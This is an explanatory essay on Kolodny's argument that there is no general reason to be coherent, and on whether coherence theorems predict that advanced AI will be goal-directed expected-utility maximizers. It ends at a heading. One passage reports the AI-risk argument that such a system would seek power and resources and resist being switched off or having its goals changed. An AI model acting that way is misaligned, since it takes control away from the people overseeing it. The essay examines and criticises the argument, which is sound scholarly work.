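# Niko Kolodny's "Why Be Rational?" and whether AI agents are pushed towards coherence

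## Two questions about coherence: what an agent ought to do and what an AI will do

An agent is coherent when its beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together. Someone who believes a shop is open and also believes it is shut is incoherent. So is someone who intends to catch a train and knows they must go to the station to catch it, but doesn't intend to go there. Philosophers disagree about whether incoherence is a fault in itself or only a sign that something else has gone wrong. In "Why Be Rational?" (*Mind*, 2005), the philosopher Niko Kolodny argued that people have no general reason to keep their beliefs and intentions coherent.

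There is a separate debate about coherence in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people want. Since the late 2000s, writers on AI risk have argued that a capable enough AI system will end up with coherent preferences, in a technical sense from economics, and that such a system may pursue goals of its own in ways people cannot easily stop. Kolodny's paper deals with neither AI nor utility theory, so readers have to infer what it implies for the AI debate. That inference is likely to go wrong if they confuse whether an agent ought to be coherent with whether an AI system will be.

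### Reasons and rational requirements

Kolodny separates two things that people mean by "ought". If a building is on fire, the people inside ought to leave. The fire is a reason to leave, meaning a fact that counts in favour of leaving, and it is a conclusive reason unless something weightier counts against leaving. This does not depend on whether leaving fits with their other plans, so they ought to leave even if they intend to stay and finish lunch.

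A smoker who intends to have another cigarette, and knows that this means opening a new carton, in some sense "ought" to open it. This holds even if there is no reason to smoke and every reason to stop, because the "ought" comes from the relation between the smoker's intention and the step needed to carry it out. If the smoker keeps the intention and sees what it takes, but still does not intend to open the carton, the smoker's attitudes do not fit together. An observer can see this without knowing whether smoking is harmful. A rational requirement is a demand that a person's attitudes fit together, whether or not there are good reasons for any of them. Kolodny calls meeting such demands "subjective rationality".

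A person can meet one standard and fail the other. The smoker who opens the carton satisfies the requirement but may be acting against the balance of reasons. Someone who stays at a desk in the burning building, believing that the alarm is a drill, may have perfectly coherent attitudes and yet have conclusive reason to get out. Since the standards differ, it makes sense to ask what reason anyone has to meet the requirements, which is the question in Kolodny's title.

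### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

The AI debate uses a different vocabulary, and its basic item is a preference between lotteries. A lottery, in this sense, is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. A ticket with a 1% chance of a car and a 99% chance of nothing is a lottery, and so is a certain cup of tea, which just has probability 1. A utility function *u* gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome:

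$$EU(L) = p_1u(x_1) + p_2u(x_2) + \dots + p_nu(x_n)$$

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gives an example with fruit in his essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose an agent values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. Someone offers to take the agent's apple and flip a fair coin, giving it one orange on heads or three plums on tails. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, compared with 1 for keeping the apple, so the agent should take it.

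For the AI debate, an agent counts as an expected-utility maximizer if an outside observer can represent its choices as maximizing the expectation of some utility function, whether or not the agent does this sum before each decision. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If no reallocation of the money would save more lives, the administrator's purchases must fit some constant price per life, leaving aside options too large for the remaining budget. Suppose the administrator buys everything that costs less than $500,000 per life, refuses everything above $600,000, and meets no options in between. Prices of $510,000 and $590,000 both fit those choices. The administrator may have neither figure in mind, and may find the idea of pricing a life repugnant.

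When do an agent's preferences allow a representation of this kind? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, gave the classic answer. The mathematician Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, restates their theorem for a new audience. It rests on four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
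- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.
- Continuity: small enough changes in probability do not abruptly reverse a preference, so if A is better than B and B better than C, a gamble that gives A almost certainly and C otherwise still beats B.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M exactly when L has at least as much expected utility. An agent that violates any of the axioms has no such function. The particular numbers are largely arbitrary, because multiplying them all by a positive constant, or adding a constant to each, leaves every preference unchanged. An apple could be worth 100 instead of 1 if the values of the other fruit were rescaled in the same way.

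None of this gives an agent a motive to satisfy the axioms. Someone whose preferences violate them can reply that the mathematics describes only people who satisfy them. To answer this, a defender of the axioms has to show that an agent loses something by violating them, preferably something the agent already cares about.

### A penny for the same slice of pizza

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is an agent that prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No set of scores fits these preferences, because onion would have to score higher than itself.

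The agent is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza. The seller offers to replace it with pineapple for one penny, and the agent prefers pineapple enough to pay. Before handing the slice over, the seller offers onion instead, at no charge, and the agent accepts because it prefers onion to pineapple. The seller then offers mushroom, again free, and the agent accepts because it prefers mushroom to onion. The agent is back to mushroom and has one penny less. Its preferences haven't changed, so the seller could repeat the offers and collect another penny.

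This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences. The agent has also followed a dominated strategy, since it could have kept the slice and the penny. A dominated strategy is a course of action that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

The criticism is attractive because it relies only on the preferences the agent professes and the assumption that the agent would rather have a penny than not. It also doesn't require the agent to like any particular topping. Any of the six ways to rank three toppings without a cycle or a tie would have prevented the loss.

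An agent can also waste resources in this way without ever stating circular preferences. In another of Yudkowsky's cases, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She gives 8 apples for 2 oranges, then sells one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, having bought oranges for 4 apples each and sold them for less. Without trading, she would have had three more apples and the same number of oranges, so the trades were wasteful however much she values an orange.

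The pizza cycle shows only what can happen to an agent that blatantly violates transitivity. The other axioms, completeness, independence and continuity, each need their own argument. Yudkowsky presents the example as one of a large family of "coherence theorems" that all point towards expected utility. Much of the later dispute is about whether this family includes the theorems its proponents think it does.

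### From dominated strategies to dangerous AI

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has reconstructed the coherence argument, as it appears across many papers and posts on AI risk, in three steps:

1. There are coherence theorems which show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless an observer can represent it as maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
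3. So an observer will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI systems as maximizing expected utility.

Thornley laid the argument out in order to attack it, and denies that any theorem of the required kind exists.

One reason to expect advanced AI to avoid dominated strategies is its own intelligence. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the alignment researcher Rohin Shah reasons that people should not expect to catch a superintelligent agent in a failure of coherence, because the agent would also notice any failure that people could. Yudkowsky allows that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. A powerful system may go round in circles in ways too subtle for any human to detect, but for human purposes it will still look coherent. Levine appeals instead to competition. An agent with intransitive preferences pays to go round its cycle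 and ends up poorer, so over time competition may favour agents that a utility function describes well, even if nobody designed them that way.

These are reasons to expect less waste, but they may not establish as much as the argument needs. The claim about theorems concerns what an agent *would* do if someone presented it with the right series of offers. An AI system could have cyclic preferences over pizza toppings and never lose a penny, because it never meets a seller who exploits them. To rule such a system out, the claim that advanced AI avoids dominated strategies has to cover every series of offers that anyone could make, including the great majority that nobody ever will. Competition only weeds out agents for losses that actually happen, so it is weak evidence about how an agent would respond to offers it never receives. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced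 AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, accepts that exposure to loss creates some pressure towards coherence, but denies that the exposure by itself shows that an agent will change.

Writers on AI risk usually go beyond expected utility to argue that advanced AI will be goal-directed, meaning that it will consistently act to make certain future outcomes more likely, and that this could be dangerous. Grace reconstructs the longer argument in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* as follows. An agent that cares about anything does best by putting consistent values on what it cares about and maximizing their expected sum, which looks much like pursuing goals. A system that pursues goals very competently will probably be better than people at achieving them. If its goals differ from people's,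 people face a serious risk. Writers usually add that such a system would seek power and resources, since these help with almost any goal, and would resist attempts to switch it off or change its goals.

Moving from expected utility to goals is a substantial step. Shah objects that any behaviour at all can be represented as maximizing some utility function. An agent that twitches on the floor, for example, maximizes a utility function that ranks exactly those twitches highest. The worrying predictions all concern agents with a narrower kind of utility function, which ranks states of the wider world and makes money, computers and time useful to the agent.

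### A requirement and a prediction

Philosophers usually conclude from money pumps that rationality *requires* agents to satisfy the axiom in question. AI researchers use the same money pumps to conclude that sufficiently advanced agents *will* satisfy it.

Different evidence would refute the claim that agents ought to have coherent preferences and the prediction that highly capable AI systems will have them. A person with cyclic preferences among pizzas doesn't refute the first claim, which implies only that the person is irrational. A highly capable AI system with cyclic preferences would be a counterexample to the prediction. The prediction could also come true of systems to which the requirement doesn't apply. If simple trading programs with cyclic preferences go bankrupt and the others survive, nearly every program still trading will soon have acyclic preferences, though none of them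 has any notion of what it ought to prefer.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a critique of expected utility both as a description of agents and as a norm for them, sets out an argument that leads from the requirement to the prediction: if rationality requires agents to maximize expected utility, and if intelligence implies rationality, then intelligent agents will maximize expected utility. This argument works only if "rationality" means the same thing throughout, and there is good reason to doubt that it does. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish two senses. In the thin sense, which they call deflationary, an AI system is rational if it does what it is supposed to do, so intelligence and rationality go closely together. In the fuller sense, which they call representational, a system is rational if its behaviour arises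 in the proper way from internal states such as beliefs, and a system could behave intelligently without being rational in this sense. Intelligence may therefore easily imply rationality in the thin sense, but a requirement that an agent's attitudes fit together concerns rationality in the fuller sense.

Kolodny's argument is about requirements, and applying it to AI means extending it in two ways. The first is from beliefs and intentions, which his requirements govern, to preferences between lotteries, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms govern. This extension seems natural, because an observer can see what is wrong with the pizza cycle without knowing whether there is any reason to like onions, just as with the smoker and the carton. But a defender of the axioms could still reasonably ask for an argument that preferences work the same way.

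The argument also has to apply to machines as well as people. Hofweber and colleagues come closest to addressing whether it does, and they cite Kolodny's paper in a footnote on whether norms of coherence derive from norms about responding to reasons. They distinguish a person with contradictory beliefs, who is irrational, from a toaster, which is arational because norms of rationality don't apply to it. On their account, a language model trained only to predict text is closer to the toaster in this respect. Its job is to match its training data, which are full of contradictions, so a model that reproduced them would be doing that job well. Further training that rewards truthfulness can change this. The model's internal states may then have truth as their standard of correctness, which on this view is what makes a state a belief, and contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. Some AI systems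 would then be subject to a norm of consistency for their beliefs, but this leaves open whether any norm governs their preferences between lotteries.

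## Kolodny's case that there is no general reason to be coherent

"Why Be Rational?" gives three arguments against the idea that people always have a reason to do what rationality requires. Kolodny accepts that people usually have good reasons for attitudes that also fit together. Seeing customers go in and out of a shop, for example, is a reason both to believe that it is open and not to believe that it is shut. But he denies that the fit between attitudes always adds a reason of its own.

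### Bootstrapping and the scope of a requirement

A person has sufficient reason to do something if the case for it is at least strong enough to make it permissible. Suppose a man's mole has changed colour, and he has wrongly convinced himself that he lacks sufficient reason to see a doctor about it. If people had conclusive reason to meet every rational requirement, the following argument would apply to him:

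1. Whenever rationality requires something of a person, that person has conclusive reason to comply.
2. If a person believes that they lack sufficient reason to do X, rationality requires them not to intend X.
3. So if a person believes that they lack sufficient reason to do X, they have conclusive reason not to intend X.

The man would then have conclusive reason not to intend to see a doctor just because he thinks there is no good reason to go, so his mistaken belief would make itself true. This is bootstrapping, the absurd result that merely believing you have a reason gives you one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) explains that philosophers also use the word when an immoral or unreasonable attitude would generate reasons for further attitudes of that kind, as if a plan to rob a bank gave the robber a reason to buy a gun. Avoiding such results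 is one motive for separating coherence from reasons.

A defender of coherence could retreat to a weaker claim. John Broome (2007), in *Is rationality normative?*, distinguishes the view that a rational requirement always settles what a person ought to do from the view that it always counts as a reason, which other considerations can outweigh. For example, the reason not to hold contradictory beliefs might be outweighed if holding them would somehow prevent a war. But the weaker view doesn't help much with the mole. The man's belief would still add some weight to the case against seeing a doctor, which could be decisive in a close case.

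Broome's way out is to reject premise 2, which gives the requirement narrow scope. Let *B* stand for the man's believing that he lacks sufficient reason to go, *I* for his intending to go, and *R*(…) for "rationality requires that …". The two readings are:

$$\text{narrow scope: } B \rightarrow R(\lnot I) \qquad\qquad \text{wide scope: } R(B \rightarrow \lnot I)$$

On the wide-scope reading, rationality rules out only the combination of belief and intention. The man can comply by dropping either one. So even if he has conclusive reason to satisfy the whole conditional, it doesn't follow that he has conclusive reason to give up on the doctor. Broome treats other requirements the same way. Under the one he calls "krasia", rationality requires of you, roughly, that if you believe you ought to do something, you intend to do it.

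Kolodny replies that the two ways out of such a conflict are not equivalent. Someone with a job interview the next day might judge that she lacks sufficient reason to stay up watching television, but intend to stay up anyway. She can reason from the judgement to dropping the intention, but not from the intention to revising the judgement. "I'm going to stay up, so I must have sufficient reason to" is a rationalisation. She could reconsider whether she has sufficient reason, and perhaps notice that the interview isn't until noon, but then she would be reasoning from the time of the interview, not from her intention.

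Kolodny generalises this into the Reasoning Test. A requirement governing a conflict between attitudes A and B has wide scope only if a person can reason from the content of A to dropping B, and from the content of B to dropping A. The television case fails the test, but a conflict between two contradictory beliefs passes, since a person can reason from either belief to giving up the other. This doesn't undermine his argument, because the bootstrapping problem arises even if only some requirements have narrow scope.

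How much the test proves depends on what a requirement governs. Kolodny has in mind requirements on how people revise their attitudes, while Broome's formulas concern the attitudes a person has at a single time. If the viewer talks herself into thinking the programme is worth a bad night, she no longer has the combination that a wide-scope requirement rules out. Broome can say that she reached that view by bad reasoning, which is a separate fault. A ban on that kind of reasoning would not reintroduce bootstrapping, because she could still revise her judgement on other grounds. This is probably the most vulnerable point in Kolodny's case. Broome defended wide scope against him in a separate reply in *Mind*.

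But according to Conor McHugh's review in *Mind*, Benjamin Kiesewetter argues in *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017) that a version of the bootstrapping problem affects wide-scope requirements too. To see how it might, suppose the man cannot shake off his belief about the mole before the clinic closes. He can then satisfy the conditional only by not intending to go, so a conclusive reason to satisfy it starts to look like a conclusive reason to stay at home.

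### What the reason could be

Kolodny next argues that if there is always a reason to be coherent, someone should be able to say what it is. This argument does not depend on scope.

An obvious suggestion is that coherence helps people do what they ought to do, but it doesn't always. In one of Broome's examples, someone believes that she ought not to sell her car, when in fact she ought to. If she is coherent, she will intend to keep it and probably will, so she would do better to be incoherent.

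Kolodny objects that even if coherence is the best policy in the long run, a reason to adopt a policy is not automatically a reason to follow it on an occasion when doing so does no good. Broome explores the long-run defence of coherence at length and would like it to work. He grants that people ought to have what he calls the rational faculty, a set of dispositions and abilities that causes a person to meet many rational requirements. Plausibly, no other faculty humans could have would do more to help them achieve what they ought to achieve. He also imagines a world where people who believe whatever comes into their heads do well and coherent people do badly. People there seem to have no obligation to have the rational faculty, which suggests that its usefulness is what makes it worth having here.

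Even if a person ought to have the rational faculty, they may have no reason to meet each requirement that the faculty causes them to meet. Broome compares this to a patient who ought to take a drug for a serious disease, though the drug will make the patient unsteady. The patient has no reason to be unsteady. Kolodny discussed the value of rational dispositions in a later paper.

Broome also tries starting from *full* rationality, which means meeting every requirement, so that the connection is logical instead of causal. He doubts the inference is valid, because if you ought to buy paint and decorate your kitchen, but are never going to decorate it, you may have no reason to buy the paint. His bigger worry is that nobody can be fully rational. And if we consider psychologically impossible traits, full rationality isn't the most useful of them, because a person who broke the requirements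 in cases like the car example would achieve more.

Another possible reason to be coherent is self-preservation. A creature whose attitudes never fitted together would hardly count as having beliefs and intentions, so anyone with a reason to remain an agent might seem to have a reason to be coherent. Kolodny answers that a single lapse, such as the television viewer's, doesn't threaten anyone's agency.

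The remaining possibility is that coherence is valuable in itself. Kolodny sees no reason to believe this, and the smoker with the new carton helps explain why. It is hard to see anything good in the fit between the intention to smoke and the intention to open the carton. Even if that fit had some small value, a defender would still have to explain why coherence has such value in every case.

A defender of coherence could justify rational requirements separately, giving one reason to follow those on belief and another to follow those on intention. But the defender would still have to show that the car owner has a reason to form the intention that makes her worse off.

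The philosopher Nicholas Southwood rejects the demand for an independent justification. He compares it to the question "why be moral?" In his view, someone who will accept only an answer from outside morality, such as self-interest, has misunderstood what moral demands are. Likewise, he thinks failing to find an outside reason to be rational shouldn't shake anyone's belief that rational requirements have force. People can fairly ask instead for an account of these requirements that makes sense of their force.

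Coons and Faraci (2010) set out Southwood's account in *First-Personal Authority and the Normativity of Rationality*. On this account, rational requirements are demands of a person's own standpoint, which is made up of their beliefs, aims, values and so on. Someone who intends to read all of Dostoyevsky is required, from their own standpoint, to make decisions that will get it done. By meeting this demand, they honour their authority over their own attitudes.

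Broome has some sympathy with this. He is inclined to think that rational requirements do give reasons, though he calls himself agnostic, and he notes that morality surely gives reasons even though it is notoriously hard to explain why. But he doesn't think Southwood has explained anything. He objects that calling a requirement relative to a person's standpoint adds nothing to what its conditional form already specifies.

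Coons and Faraci argue that Southwood's account also brings back bootstrapping. If rational requirements get their force from the need to honour one's standpoint, then escaping a conflict by dropping a belief that belongs to the standpoint dishonours it, other things being equal. The wide-scope reply to bootstrapping, which relies on people being free to drop the belief, would therefore fail. Someone who came to believe in human evolution for no reason would have a genuine reason to reject the literal truth of Genesis. Because every proposition entails itself, this person would even have a reason to believe in evolution just from already believing in it. Coons and Faraci also describe Alan, who intends to drink gin and believes that the glass in front of him contains it, when it actually contains petrol. On Southwood's account, Alan is under a genuine demand to drink the petrol.

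Southwood's comparison with morality illustrates that a reason can exist even if no one can explain it. But the comparison is most convincing where people are already confident that there is a reason. Almost everyone is sure that there is a reason not to be cruel, while far fewer would be sure that the car owner has a reason to intend to keep her car.

### Reasons a person can reason from

Kolodny's remaining argument starts from the premise that a fact is a reason for someone to have an attitude only if that person can reason from the fact to the attitude. A person cannot reason to a belief from the thought that rationality requires it, so the fact that rationality requires a belief is not a reason to hold it.

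Broome has a helpful example, although he uses it for another purpose. You believe that it is raining, and that if it is raining the snow will melt. Given these beliefs, rationality requires you to believe that the snow will melt. You can draw this conclusion from the rain without thinking about your own beliefs or a rule that connects them. If you tried to reason "rationality requires me to believe that the snow will melt, so it will melt", you would be drawing a conclusion about snow from a fact about your own mind. With intentions, the thought that rationality requires them usually adds nothing. For example, a person who sees conclusive reason to leave a burning building gains nothing by also thinking that rationality requires the intention to leave.

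Broome considers a theory on which your beliefs about the rain and the snow are together a reason to believe that the snow will melt, but he concludes that it begs the question. The theory does let you respond to this reason without ever thinking about it. However, everyone agrees that rationality requires the further belief, and the theory simply calls that requirement a reason.

Kolodny's premise that people must be able to reason from their reasons is open to doubt. In an example philosophers often use, your friends are waiting at home to throw you a surprise party. That seems to be a reason for you to go home, but you can't reason from it without spoiling the surprise. Even if the premise is right, a person might always have *some* reason to do what rationality requires, without the requirement itself being that reason, as Broome points out. Kolodny needs his other two arguments to rule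 this out.

Some defenders of coherence accept that people don't weigh it alongside other considerations. They suggest that coherence instead sets limits on deliberation, so that a person should rule out incoherent combinations of attitudes before weighing anything. This would explain why nobody reasons from "rationality requires it", but it doesn't yet explain why the car owner should keep to those limits.

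### The Transparency Account

If there is no general reason to be coherent, why does incoherence feel like something a person ought to fix? Kolodny's answer is the Transparency Account, which is built around two core requirements:

- C+: if a person believes that they have conclusive reason to have some attitude, rationality requires them to have it.
- C−: if a person believes that they lack sufficient reason to have some attitude, rationality requires them not to have it.

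Both requirements have narrow scope, and both apply only to people who already have a belief about their reasons. The television viewer thinks that her interview gives her conclusive reason to go to bed. She feels that she ought to intend to go, and Kolodny attributes this feeling to the force of that apparent reason. Her attention is on the interview rather than on the requirement. If she has the date wrong and there is no interview, she will feel the same force even though the interview gives her no reason to go. Rationality therefore seems normative to the person it applies to, even when there is no reason to comply.

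The account also explains what other people say about her. A friend who knows that the interview is next week can still call her irrational for staying up when she thinks she shouldn't. The friend is saying that her intention conflicts with her own view of her reasons, and needn't think that she has any reason to go to bed.

Kolodny leaves open whether two familiar requirements, means-end coherence and logical consistency, can be derived from C+ and C−. One might try to derive means-end coherence from C+. If you believe you have conclusive reason to pursue an end, and you see that some step is necessary for it, you will normally come to believe you have conclusive reason to take that step, and C+ then requires you to intend it. But this doesn't work for the smoker who sees no good reason to smoke. C− requires the smoker to drop the intention to smoke, and neither core requirement favours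 opening the carton. Consistency raises a similar problem. An author may think the evidence supports each sentence in a long book, and also supports the belief that the book contains at least one mistake. These beliefs are inconsistent, but the author doesn't think any of them lacks sufficient reason.

Jonathan Way (2009), in *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality*, asks whether rationality is normative, like morality and prudence, or not, like etiquette and freemasonry. On Kolodny's Transparency Account, it is not. Way argues that rationality is normative on an alternative account based on subjective reasons, which are roughly the reasons a person would have if their beliefs were true. Bridges (2009), in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency*, argues that Kolodny's account doesn't even explain why rationality *appears* normative, and Kolodny replied in *Mind*. Coons and Faraci's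 view is closer to Kolodny's. They suggest that rationality appears normative because people who meet its requirements are making their best attempt to honour what matters to them.

### Requirements without reasons

Kiesewetter has a more basic objection: he finds it unclear what it means to call something a rational requirement if people may have no reason to meet it. He also argues that people are always open to criticism when they are irrational, and that this sort of criticism is correct only if they had decisive reason not to do what they did. He concludes that everyone always has decisive reason to be rational.

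Broome's paper suggests a way to resist the second step. Failing to meet a rational requirement is evidence that someone lacks the rational faculty, or doesn't have it to the highest degree. People plausibly ought to have this faculty, so criticizing them for the failure can be fair even if they had no reason to meet that particular requirement.

Kiesewetter agrees with Kolodny that nobody has given a good explanation of why people should always be coherent. He concludes that there are no rational requirements of coherence, and that rationality consists in responding correctly to the reasons a person's evidence makes available. On this view, incoherence is a sign that something else has gone wrong. If the television viewer's evidence supports going to bed, her intention to stay up is mistaken, and if it doesn't, her judgement that she should go is mistaken. An observer can therefore know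 that at least one of her attitudes is at odds with her reasons without knowing which.

Means and ends are harder for Kiesewetter, because a person's reasons may permit both pursuing an end and not taking the necessary step. He answers that such a person typically has decisive reason to make up their mind, since otherwise they risk wasting effort on an end they will never reach. McHugh objects that a person's attitudes can guarantee a mistake in a way that is very hard to detect, and that such a person doesn't seem irrational in the way that the viewer does. He suggests that Kiesewetter may have to give up the idea that incoherence *makes* people irrational.

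Kolodny and Kiesewetter therefore disagree about what rationality is, but not about whether coherence as such supplies a reason. *Structural rationality and the separateness of requirements* (2026), an article in *Synthese*, allows that coherence may have no normative significance in isolation, but argues that it still belongs in wider theories of rationality, justification and response to evidence, where it works together with other things worth having. This could vindicate coherence as part of a good way of forming beliefs. It would not by itself show that someone like the smoker, whose intentions fit together but have nothing else to recommend them, has a reason to be coherent.

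## What the coherence theorems prove about an agent's behaviour

Advanced AI systems might be coherent even if people have no general reason to be. Writers on AI risk have usually used coherence theorems to support this prediction. Shah objected in 2018 that the prediction is empty because any behaviour would fit it, and Thornley objected in 2023 that the theorems don't support it.

### Every policy maximizes something

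An agent's policy specifies what it would do after every possible history of the world so far. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah takes an arbitrary policy and builds a utility function to fit it, where *h* is a history and *a* an action:

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The agent scores 1 at every step and any other policy scores less, so the agent maximizes *U* perfectly.

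A commenter who had co-written an earlier paper with a similar construction pointed out that this one can fail if the agent's life can end. Suppose the policy is to walk into a pit at the first step, which ends the agent's life with a score of 1. An agent that stepped round the pit would lose that point but could then follow the policy for nine more steps and score 9, so walking into the pit would not maximize *U*. Giving the agent 0 at every step after it departs from the policy fixes this. Shah had assumed that the agent goes on for ever, in which case either version works.

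The construction covers agents that nobody would call goal-directed. Besides the robot that only twitches, Shah describes an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with "A" and another that follows a randomly generated policy. Nobody can pump money out of these agents, and it is hard to say what exploiting a twitching robot would mean. Shah thinks such an agent could still be intelligent in a sense, because some part of it might predict the world very accurately without influencing what it does.

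The same move makes sense of the customer who pays a penny to go from mushroom pizza back to mushroom pizza. Suppose the customer's utility depends on the time as well as the topping, and ranks pineapple highest at the first step, onion at the second and mushroom at the third. Then the customer has paid a penny for the sequence it wanted. An observer would find the trades foolish only if they already knew that the customer cares about slices and not sequences, which they can't infer from the trades alone.

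Shah suggests thinking of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. With ten possible outcomes there are 45 pairs to choose between, but if the agent's choices are transitive, a single ranking of the ten covers them all. If the agent can also choose between gambles on those outcomes, there are infinitely many choices, but ten numbers, one for each outcome, are still enough to describe them if the axioms hold. The theorem doesn't restrict which outcomes get the high numbers, so an AI that ranks human extinction first can satisfy the axioms as well as one that ranks it last.

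The claim that an agent is coherent rules out more behaviour if utility attaches only to states of the world. *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024) uses a setting in which each action determines the next state and only the final state has value. Suppose an agent ends in state P when it could have reached Q, and from a different starting point ends in Q when it could have reached P. It can be maximizing value only if it values P and Q equally. Behaviour can therefore count as evidence against coherence, but only because of an assumption about what the agent cares about. Shah's point is that the theorem doesn't supply this assumption, since it applies to histories as well as to states.

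Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, accepts Shah's mathematics but thinks he attacks a claim that Yudkowsky never made. Kosoy reads the theorems as showing that expected utility is the right way to model an agent already assumed to have goals. Kosoy adds that even this claim has little content without further restrictions on the utility function, and that researchers should look for better assumptions from which to study goal-directed behaviour. Shah answers that, whatever Yudkowsky meant, readers come away believing that the theorems show advanced AI will have goals. Yudkowsky replied in 2026 that training would remove preferences for going round in circles.

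Shah and Kosoy disagree less than the exchange suggests, because both think goal-directedness has to come from something other than the theorems. Shah has since said he thinks people are likely to build goal-directed AI, and that there are plausible arguments for this that don't rely on coherence. His original post already allowed for one such route, in which engineers write a utility function explicitly into a system. The function would have to be fairly simple, and simple utility functions seem especially likely to produce goal-directed behaviour.

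### What the cited theorems cover

Thornley thinks that some capable agents would not be expected-utility maximizers at all. His objection is compatible with Shah's, though the two seem to conflict, because they concern different outcomes. Shah allows outcomes to be whole histories, including the agent's own actions. Thornley asks about preferences between more ordinary things, such as sums of money, and an agent's preferences between those can fail to fit any utility function.

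He goes through the theorems that writers on AI risk have cited and finds that none of them links failing to maximize expected utility with dominated strategies. Neither the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem nor a similar one by the statistician Leonard Savage is about losses. Savage's theorem derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given.

Dutch book arguments do concern losses. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain would pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 60p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. They would spend £1.20 and get back £1. But the fault is in their beliefs, and avoiding it doesn't constrain their preferences.

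The Complete Class Theorem comes closest to proving that incoherent agents choose dominated policies. It shows that a policy avoids domination exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. However, it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent with incomplete preferences will choose a dominated policy.

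A more recent result suggests that the link is also weak in the other direction. In *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026), Shuo Li presents proofs, produced jointly with Jingni Yang, that an agent can satisfy Savage's axioms and still be indifferent between an option and one that dominates it. *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) explains how. Savage's framework allows an event of positive probability to be divided into infinitely many cells that each have probability zero. Suppose the prize in every cell improves, by amounts that shrink towards zero. For any positive amount, only finitely many cells improve by more than that, and together they have probability zero. The expected gain is therefore smaller than any positive amount, so it is zero. A real machine is unlikely to lose money this way, because the case needs an infinitely fine division of possibilities,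 but maximizing expected utility and avoiding dominated options are evidently different properties.

### The egg and the wedding album

Thornley argues that completeness is a substantive assumption, even though an agent that faces two options has to do something, because an agent can lack a preference in two different ways. One is indifference. Suppose an agent has no preference between two pots that each hold ten dollars. If someone adds a dollar to one pot, the agent will prefer that pot, which shows that it was indifferent before.

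Now suppose the agent is choosing between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. It may prefer neither, and still prefer neither when the egg comes with an extra dollar. This is a preferential gap, a lack of preference that remains after a small improvement to one of the options. No utility function can represent it, because the album would have to score the same as the egg both with and without the dollar, but the egg has to score higher with the dollar than without it.

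An agent with a gap in its preferences may pick arbitrarily if it has to choose, and an observer could easily mistake this for indifference or error. For this reason, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes the usual way of collecting data on human preferences, which makes people pick one of two answers and doesn't let them say that the two are incomparable. A fully rational person can therefore look only partly rational.

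There is a money pump aimed at agents with gaps. Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The agent strictly prefers A to A− and has gaps between the other pairs:

$$A \succ A^-, \qquad A \parallel B, \qquad B \parallel A^-$$

The agent can take A now or move on to a second choice, between B and A−. It doesn't prefer A to B, so it may move on. It doesn't prefer B to A−, so it may then take A−. If it does both, it ends up with the egg but a dollar less than if it had taken A at the start.

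The pizza customer strictly preferred every swap, but this agent's preferences permit each step without requiring it. The agent can therefore also follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After passing up A, it takes B rather than A−. It has gone from egg to album, which is no loss by its own preferences.

The proof shows that this policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down A and can now choose only P or Q. The policy would conflict with its preferences if it ruled out P for being worse than A and left the agent with Q, which is even worse than P. But then both options would be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would have taken A at the start. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades it will face, and that it can reason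 by backward induction, which means working out what it would do later and using that to decide what to do now.

The second assumption is the hardest to meet, because real offers often arrive without warning. Thornley answers that an agent that loses out to an unexpected offer does so because of its ignorance, not its preferences, like someone who didn't buy what turned out to be the winning lottery ticket. The policy also needs less foresight than the proof suggests. In the case of the egg and the album, the agent only has to remember that it turned down A.

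*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* explains that the most extensive set of money-pump arguments, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, first defends completeness and then uses it to defend the other three axioms. If the defence of completeness fails, the arguments for the other three lose a premise. The money pump against the pizza customer still works, but it only rules out cyclic preferences. Shah offered a short proof that an agent immune to money pumps can't have cyclic preferences, and Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it isn't enough. The preferences about the egg and the album contain no cycle, yet no utility function fits them.

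### Did anyone hold the view Thornley attacks?

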